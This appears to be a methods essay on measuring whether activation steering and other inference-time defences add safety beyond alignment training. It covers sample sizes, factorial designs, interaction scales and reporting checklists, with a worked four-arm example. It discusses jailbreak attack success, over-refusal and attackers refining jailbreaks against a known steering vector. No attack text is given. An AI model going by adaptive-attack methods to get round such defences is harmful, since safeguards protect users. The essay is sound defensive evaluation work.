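Tuning for low attack success alone rewards a model for refusing everything. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that several inference-time defences, tested on models that reason before answering, either lowered attack success but increased over-refusal or had little effect. The trade-off was sharpest on Olmo-3-7B-Think. Researchers should therefore decide before the trial how much over-refusal and lost ability they will accept.

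Finding "no significant increase" in over-refusal is too weak a test, because a small experiment can easily miss a real increase. Drug trials instead use a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss researchers would accept. The treatment passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss falls below it. With a margin of 2 percentage points, an interval of −1 to +1.5 for the increase in over-refusal passes and an interval of −1 to +4 fails, though neither shows a significant increase.

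This standard takes a lot of data. If a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and steering doesn't actually change that rate, the trial needs about 1,860 harmless prompts in each arm to have an 80% chance of passing a 2-point limit.

Raj's results depended heavily on how much lost ability he allowed. With a limit of 1 point, he found a usable steering setting for only 24 of his 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. On new questions, just 9 of the 24 still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 5 points, all 56 had a usable setting and 43 met both conditions on new questions, hardly more than the 40 that did so with a limit of 3. Raj notes that some failures at 1 point may come from wide confidence intervals rather than real damage.

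A test for side effects also needs to be able to detect them. When a trial aims to show that a drug doesn't cause some problem, ICH E10 recommends that it ordinarily include another drug that does. In a steering trial, that comparison can be the same vector at an excessive strength. If the over-refusal test finds no increase even then, a clean result at normal strength is weak evidence that steering doesn't cause over-refusal.

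### How many prompts a trial needs

Walter and Belo give the standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄. The number of prompts in each arm is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80% (80% power). Distinguishing an attack success rate of 10% from one of 5% takes about 435 prompts per arm, while distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700. Walter and Belo recommend a correction for small counts, which adds another 8% or 9% to these totals.

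Steering halves the failures in both cases, but detecting this in the safer model takes over ten times as many prompts. Walter and Belo found the same thing in factorial trials. When two treatments each multiply the failure rate by a fixed factor, the effect of one becomes harder to detect as the other becomes more effective. Good alignment training therefore makes an add-on's effect harder to measure, even if the add-on still cuts failures by the same proportion.

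An interaction needs far more data again. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why. Suppose a trial collects N answers in all, and individual scores have the same standard deviation σ in every arm. The average of n answers has a variance of σ²/n, and variances add when one average is subtracted from another. A main effect, meaning a method's average effect across the two models, compares one half of the answers with the other half:

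standard error of a main effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it involves four averages, each from a quarter of the answers:

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of answers, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many answers as detecting the main effect. An interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

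A two-arm add-on trial has the same standard error as the main effect, so its size can be used to estimate roughly how many answers a four-arm trial needs to detect an interaction. A two-arm trial large enough to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 5% one uses 870 answers. Detecting an interaction of 5 percentage points would take about 3,500 answers, and detecting one of 2.5 points would take about 14,000. The exact numbers depend on the failure rates in all four arms, because σ is larger for a rate of 40% than for one of 5%.

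The number of prompts needed also depends on the scale used to measure the interaction. In the invented example with drops of 20 and 5 points, detecting the interaction would take about 190 prompts per arm in percentage points, but about 6,100 in log-odds.

A trial that is too small can miss an interaction or exaggerate its size. A trial with 80% power to detect a main effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half that size. When such an interaction does reach statistical significance, its estimated size is on average more than three times the true value.

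If a steering vector and a decoding method together beat the trained model alone, one of them may account for the whole improvement. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* reports simulations of this situation with two drugs. If each drug provides between 35% and 65% of the benefit, showing that both contribute can take eight times as many patients as showing that the combination works.

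### Using the same prompts in every arm

Researchers can send the same prompt to every version of a model, whereas a patient in a trial usually gets only one treatment. Only prompts that get a safe response from one version and a harmful response from the other help show which version is safer. If the responses to six prompts change, all from harmful to safe, the result is significant at the 5% level, because six fair coin tosses all land the same way only once in 32 tries on average.

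The saving depends on whether the two versions fail on the same prompts. These are the numbers needed to tell 10% from 5% with 80% power:

| What steering does to individual prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Fixes 5% and breaks none | 155 |
| Fixes 6% and breaks 1% | 217 |
| The two versions' failures are unrelated | 437 |

Comparing rates of 1% and 0.5% takes about 1,570 prompts in the best case, instead of 4,700. In the over-refusal test, if steering changes the verdict on only 2% of harmless prompts, half in each direction, the number needed for a 2-point limit also falls, from 1,860 to about 390.

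In a factorial trial, researchers can calculate the interaction for each prompt by subtracting steering's effect on the less trained model from its effect on the more trained one, then average the results. They also need to group different wordings of the same request, as An and colleagues did with versions of a question.

Sampling more answers to each prompt can't replace testing more prompts. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a defence on five aligned models, with three answers per prompt sampled at a very low temperature. It omitted error bars on the grounds that the effects were much larger than any plausible variation between answers. That may well be true, but a different choice of prompts could also have changed the results, which resampling the same prompts doesn't measure.

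### Order and larger combinations

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of combined changes to language models, tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change: editing, which updates particular facts; compression, which reduces the resources needed to run a model; and unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge. It found that the order of the changes can matter as much as the choice of methods. All three kinds alter the weights, so none is an inference-time intervention in the sense used here, but the study's two measures also apply to other kinds of intervention.

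For methods A and B at fixed settings, and a score between 0 and 1, the measures are

order-free error = 1 − the better of (score with A first, score with B first)

order sensitivity = the difference between those two scores

One experiment combined MEMIT, which edits facts, with Wanda, which sets some of the weights to zero. With a quarter of the weights removed, the edits scored 0.95 in the better order and 0.71 in the worse one, giving an order-free error of 0.05 and an order sensitivity of 0.24. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not differ between the orders. In the most extreme case, an editing method scored 1 or 0 depending on whether it was applied before or after a crude form of unlearning.

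A developer can also compute a steering vector either before or after further training. The difference between the two results is the order sensitivity, which shows how risky it is to keep using a vector after further training. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also found that compression often undid edits and made unlearning harder. They did not test steering, but companies compress most models before release, so an add-on trial should use the compressed version that customers will get.

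Researchers can also combine steering and contrastive decoding in more than one way. Suppose a steering vector raises a token's score by s. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the software multiplies the trained model's scores by 1 + α and subtracts α times the reference model's scores. If the vector raises the score by s in both models, the final score rises by s. If the vector acts only on the trained model, the final score rises by (1 + α)s, which is twice as much when α is 1. Two teams could therefore both report "steering plus contrastive decoding" after applying very different amounts of steering.

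Each added method doubles the number of on/off combinations, so five methods make 32. Testing only some combinations can make effects impossible to separate. For example, if a third method is on when the first two are both on or both off, and off otherwise, its effect can't be distinguished from an interaction between those two. In *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025) analyse a simple alternative: switching each treatment on at random for each test case. They prove that a probability of one half for every treatment is close to the best choice, however many treatments interact at once. In a safety trial, software could switch each method on with probability one half for each prompt.

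### Attackers who know about the defence

Testing with a fixed set of jailbreaks gives every defence an unfair advantage. If attackers refined the jailbreaks against the unmodified model, almost any change to its activations may make them fail, even adding a sham vector. Researchers should therefore refine the jailbreaks separately against each arm of the trial, with the same number of attempts and the same access. At least one attacker should know how the defence works and have the vector.

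Such attacks take a lot of work, so the samples tend to be small. In Russinovich's test, an attacker who had the exact vector succeeded in 2 of 52 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%. The 435 cases needed to tell 10% from 5% would each be a separate harmful goal that needs its own search for a working attack.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Researchers testing a safety method write their prompts or take them from a benchmark, and nobody knows how closely these resemble what users and attackers will send. Clinical trials have less of this problem because they recruit people with the disease, who more or less resemble the patients doctors will treat later. A confidence interval describes how much the result might change with other prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't cover a new kind of prompt.

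Every arm of a trial on a model can start from an identical copy, so researchers don't have to assign subjects at random or wait for a treatment to wear off, as they might in a clinical trial. But testing one model on five thousand prompts is more like measuring one patient five thousand times than running a trial with five thousand patients, so a general claim about steering needs several models. A developer may also retrain a model every few months and would then have to repeat the trial, whereas human biology stays much the same from year to year.

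Attackers also adapt faster than diseases do. Bacteria and viruses become resistant to drugs, and ICH E10 notes that even similar AIDS drugs can be worth combining because together they delay resistance. Unlike pathogens, attackers can study a defence once it is public and share what works, so its add-on effect may shrink even if the model and the vector stay the same. A developer who relies on the defence has to keep repeating the attacks after release.

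## What a report on combined methods should contain

If a paper leaves out one of the four arms, or reports only the best of several steering strengths, readers can't work out what steering added to training. Medical researchers address incomplete reporting with checklists. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials. In that review, journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete information on 25 of 27 items than journals that did not, although the endorsing journals may already have been more careful.

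### Two existing checklists

*Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023) adapts CONSORT to factorial trials, following a survey of 104 panellists from 14 countries. It changes 16 of the 37 items and adds one, a requirement to report results separately for each treatment group. Researchers should also say why they chose a factorial design, whether they expected an interaction, and which groups they compared, and should report the estimated interaction with its confidence interval. CONSORT 2025 has since replaced the 2010 list, but Hopewell and colleagues advise researchers to keep using the factorial extension until it is updated to match.

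According to one item in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025), researchers should state whether they want to know a treatment's effect in the presence of the other treatment (the add-on effect) or in its absence (the stand-alone effect). Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues looked for published examples of this and found none that were good enough, so they adapted two.

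The same guidance warns against using a test for interaction to choose the analysis. Some researchers pool the arms if the test is not significant and compare them separately if it is. Since these tests usually have little power, researchers often pool arms that differ, which biases their estimates. A team that cares about the trained model can avoid this problem by planning from the start to compare the two trained arms directly.

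Sun wrote a seven-point checklist for studies of truthfulness methods. Researchers should:

1. report any overlap between training and test questions
2. use judges from several model families
3. try at least two wordings of the judge's instructions
4. compare the method with simple changes in sampling, using equal token limits
5. analyse answer length and refusals separately
6. give confidence intervals based on paired answers
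7. repeat the evaluation.

Neither checklist is enough for a combination of alignment training and an inference-time intervention. These are the eight things a report on such a combination should contain:

| What to report | In CONSORT? | In the truthfulness checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Result and number of prompts for every arm | Yes | No |
| Add-on effect, with its interval | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction, with its interval, in percentage points and as a ratio | On one scale | No |
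| Share of prompts at the ceiling or floor | No | No |
| Scores from judges of at least two model families | No | Yes |
| The same token limit in every arm | No | Yes |
| Over-refusal, lost ability and running cost | Harms only | Refusals only |
| Every strength tried, and the rule for choosing one | No | No |

### Why each item matters

Readers can calculate any effect or interaction themselves from the counts for all four arms. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* describes a similar layout for medical studies without random assignment. The counts should include lost data. Sun's original scoring script could fall back on a rule of thumb when a call to the judge failed. If steering garbles some answers, such failures may be more common in the steered arms.

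An operator needs the add-on effect to decide whether to switch the intervention on, and its interval shows how far off the estimate might be.

The interaction needs two scales because two methods that each work alone always interact on at least one of them, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out. The proof is short. Let a be the attack success rate with neither method, b with steering alone, c with training alone and d with both. If there is no interaction in percentage points, d = b + c − a. If there is no interaction in ratios, d = b × c ÷ a. Both can be true only if

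(b − a) × (c − a) = 0

which means that steering or training does nothing by itself. A paper that uses only one scale may therefore hide an interaction that the other would reveal. Medical papers often do this. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* reviewed randomised trials in leading journals and found that over 80% reported differences in a treatment's effect on a relative scale only.

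The share of prompts at the ceiling (always answered harmfully) or the floor (never answered harmfully) shows how much room the intervention had to change the results. An attack success rate of 8% could come from a small risk on every attack, which a weak intervention might reduce, or from certain failure on a few attacks, which it might not change. Researchers can estimate this share by sampling ten answers to each prompt from the unsteered model, then counting the prompts with no harmful answers and the prompts with ten. The counts are only a rough guide, since a model with a 25% chance of answering a prompt harmfully will still give ten safe answers about 6% of the time.

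Judges need to come from different families because the choice of judge can reverse a result, as it did for self-critique. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Sun scored the same 100 answers with three versions and got 76%, 80% and 83%. Rerunning the same judge changed the learned adapter's result from −2.0 to +1.0 points, though both intervals included zero. Researchers should keep every answer so that others can score it with a later judge. A safety team may have to withhold the harmful text, but it can still publish the verdicts.

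Every arm needs the same token limit, because an answer that is cut off early has less chance to contain something harmful or to correct a mistake. The report should also give the share of answers cut off in each arm.

Over-refusal and lost ability can cancel out a gain in safety, and extra computation can make a small gain not worth having. By Sun's estimates, DoLa took about 1.3 times as much computation as greedy decoding, self-critique took twice as much, and concise chain-of-thought prompting took about half as much. Concise chain-of-thought prompting also had one of the largest gains.

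Researchers should list every intervention strength they tried because the best of many settings can look good by luck. The list also helps operators with other priorities, since one who can accept more refusals may prefer a stronger setting than the researchers chose.

A complete report can still describe a poor trial. Hopewell and colleagues say that CONSORT is not meant for grading quality. Similarly, a paper could include all eight items but test only outdated jailbreaks.

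### Wording the claims

Researchers often write "no effect" when a result is not statistically significant. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out that such a result may mean either that the effect is negligible or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect it.

Equivalence testing can tell these apart. It works like the non-inferiority test for over-refusal, except that the margin limits the effect in both directions and the whole confidence interval must lie inside it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the margin beforehand. Otherwise researchers could widen it until their result fit.

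The table applies this to the change in attack success when steering is added to a trained model. The margin is 1 percentage point in either direction, and a negative number means steering made the model safer.

| 95% interval, in points | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| −5.2 to −0.8 | Steering adds to training |
| −0.5 to +0.7 | Steering adds nothing that matters |
| −0.8 to −0.2 | Steering adds to training, but too little to matter |
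| −4.0 to +1.5 | Undetermined |
| +0.6 to +3.0 | Steering makes the trained model less safe |

"Adds" requires an interval that excludes zero on the safer side, and "adds nothing that matters" requires one that lies inside the margin. The third row meets both conditions, which can happen in a very large experiment. Tomek and colleagues use a 90% interval for equivalence because their method consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. Using the 95% interval here too is slightly stricter, but it leaves readers only one set of intervals to follow.

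No formula sets the margin. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking, among other questions, which result would be just large enough to change practice. For steering, that is the smallest reduction in harmful answers that would justify its side effects and other drawbacks. For ratios, researchers could borrow the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that pharmacologists use to decide whether two versions of a drug are equivalent, but it has no special meaning for language models. The margin must also be smaller than the room for improvement. If a model answers 1% of attacks harmfully and the margin is 2 percentage points, even a perfect defence would count as adding nothing that matters.

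Sun's adapter shows how the verdict can depend on the amount of data. On 100 questions, the interval of −13 to +5 points leaves the effect undetermined under any reasonable margin. On all 817 questions, the interval is −4.9 to +1.1 points. With a margin of 2 points, this rules out a worthwhile gain but not a harmful loss, so the data still don't support the verdict "adds nothing that matters".

The same rules apply to interactions. As an example of good reporting, Kahan and colleagues quote a dental trial in which the interaction between two treatments for bleeding gums was 1.7, with an interval of −3.8 to 7.3. The trial report described the interaction as "neither statistically nor clinically significant". It was not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. Its clinical significance depends on whether a difference of 7.3 would matter to patients, and the quoted passage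 gives no threshold for that.

A non-significant add-on effect does not show that two methods overlap, because the experiment may have been too small, or the vector may not work on that kind of model, with or without training. Even an add-on effect inside the margin does not rule out that the vector doesn't work on that kind of model. A claim of overlap needs evidence about the interaction. An interaction in percentage points is not enough, because two methods that prevent failures independently will also produce one. To claim more overlap than chance would produce, researchers need to measure the interaction as a ratio and find that its whole interval indicates a weaker effect after training.

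### A worked report

Suppose a team tests two versions of a chat model, one with safety training and one without, and runs each version with and without a refusal vector. Each of these four arms gets its own 1,000 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless prompts, drawn at random from the same two pools. The team sets margins in advance of 1 percentage point for attack success, 2 percentage points for over-refusal, and 0.80 to 1.25 for the interaction, measured as a ratio.

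For each model, the team tries five steering strengths on separate prompts and keeps the one with the lowest attack success among those that leave over-refusal below 10%. Every answer has a limit of 512 tokens, and steering adds 1% to the running time. The team also samples ten answers to each of the 1,000 attacks from the trained model without steering. All ten answers are safe for 850 attacks, and all ten are harmful for 20.

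These are the main results:

| Arm | Harmful answers to 1,000 attacks | Refusals of 1,000 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 400 | 20 |
| Steering only | 240 | 35 |
| Safety training only | 80 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 60 |

Steering lowers the trained model's attack success rate from 8% to 5%, so the add-on effect is −3.0 points. Because the two arms used different prompts, their variances add:

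standard error = √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) = 0.011, or 1.1 points

The 95% interval runs from −5.2 to −0.8, which is 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.2 points, on either side of the estimate. The same calculation gives a stand-alone effect of −16.0 points with a standard error of 2.06.

The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −3.0 − (−16.0) = 13.0 points, with a standard error of √(1.10² + 2.06²), or about 2.33. *Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) describes the general method for comparing two separate estimates when each has its own standard error.

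For the ratio scale, the team works with logarithms. Steering multiplies the rate of harmful answers by 0.60 without training and by 0.625 with it, so the interaction is 0.625 ÷ 0.60 = 1.04. The variance of the logarithm of a rate is approximately 1 ÷ (harmful answers) − 1 ÷ (prompts). Adding up the four arms gives

standard error = √(1/400 + 1/240 + 1/80 + 1/50 − 4/1,000) = 0.188

The team multiplies and divides 1.04 by e^(1.96 × 0.188), which is about 1.44, to get the ends of the interval.

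| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone effect | −16.0 points | −20.0 to −12.0 |
| Add-on effect | −3.0 points | −5.2 to −0.8 |
| Interaction in points | +13.0 points | +8.4 to +17.6 |
| Stand-alone effect as a ratio | × 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Add-on effect as a ratio | × 0.625 | 0.44 to 0.88 |
| Interaction as a ratio | 1.04 | 0.72 to 1.50 |
| Change in the trained model's over-refusal | +1.0 point | −1.0 to +3.0 |

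A second judge from another model family counts 95 and 68 harmful answers in the two trained arms, compared with the first judge's 80 and 50. Its estimate of the add-on effect is −2.7 points, with an interval of −5.1 to −0.3. Both judges' results therefore support the claim that steering adds to training. If only one had, the team would have had to report both results and leave the claim undetermined.

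The data permit three sentences:

1. On these attacks, steering adds to safety training, lowering the attack success rate by 3.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 5.2).
2. Steering prevents 13.0 fewer harmful answers per 100 attacks after safety training than without it (8.4 to 17.6), but whether it prevents a smaller share of them is undetermined (ratio 1.04, interval 0.72 to 1.50).
3. Whether steering raises over-refusal by more than the 2-point margin is undetermined (+1.0 point, interval −1.0 to +3.0).

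The first sentence does not say that the gain is large enough to matter, because the interval includes reductions smaller than the 1-point margin.

The large interaction in the second sentence is weak evidence about how the methods work. With no interaction in percentage points, the combined rate would have been 24% + 8% − 40%, or −8%, which is impossible. With no interaction in ratios, it would have been 4.8%, close to the 5% the team found. But the team can't claim that the methods work independently, because the interval extends well beyond the range of 0.80 to 1.25. Most of this uncertainty comes from the trained arms, which had only 130 harmful answers between them, so extra prompts would help most there.

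The example leaves out general ability, which the team would have to treat in the same way as over-refusal.

Suppose the team had used only 200 prompts per arm and found the same rates. The interval would have been −25.0 to −7.0 points for the stand-alone effect and −7.8 to +1.8 for the add-on effect. Only the first interval excludes zero, but this would not show that training made steering redundant, because steering still removed 40% of the failures in the untrained model and 37.5% in the trained one. Researchers often conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, which *Investigating Heterogeneity of Effects and Associations Using Interaction Terms* describes as a common misinterpretation.

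### A minimum version for small groups

All this may be too much for a small group. The worked report needs 8,000 answers for its main results, 10,000 more to measure the ceiling and floor, and still more to choose the steering strengths. It also needs a second judge and a matched model without safety training, which could cost more than everything else combined. A university group with one graphics processor might reasonably choose to test steering on several trained models instead, since a result from one model may not apply to others.

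Much of the list costs almost nothing, however. Any group that has run the experiment already knows its counts, token limits, running time and the strengths it tried, and only has to write them down. The expensive part is the comparison with a less trained model, and a group that makes no claim about overlap can leave it out. A minimum report would contain:

- results for the trained model with and without the intervention, on the same prompts, with the number of failures fixed and the number of new ones caused
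- the add-on effect with its interval
- over-refusal on harmless prompts and one test of general ability, also with intervals
- a second judge's verdicts on a random sample of answers from both arms
- the strengths tried, the rule for choosing one, the token limit and the running cost.

Using the same prompts in both arms saves a great deal. Suppose a group has only 300 attacks. The trained model fails on 24 of them, and steering fixes 12 of these failures but causes 2 new ones. The attack success rate falls from 8% to 4.7%, a drop of 3.3 points, and for paired answers

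standard error = √(12 + 2 − (12 − 2)² ÷ 300) ÷ 300 = 0.0123, or about 1.2 points

The interval is −5.7 to −0.9 points, almost as narrow as the one in the worked report, which used 1,000 prompts per arm. This interval would be wider if steering had changed more verdicts.

This group can report that steering adds to training on these attacks, but without a less trained model to compare, it can't say whether the two methods overlap, complement each other or work independently. If it publishes its prompts and the verdict on each one, another group can run the two missing arms later. The second group will need the same judge, and Sun warns that companies may change a commercial model without changing its name. Using an open model as one of the judges and recording its exact version avoids this problem.
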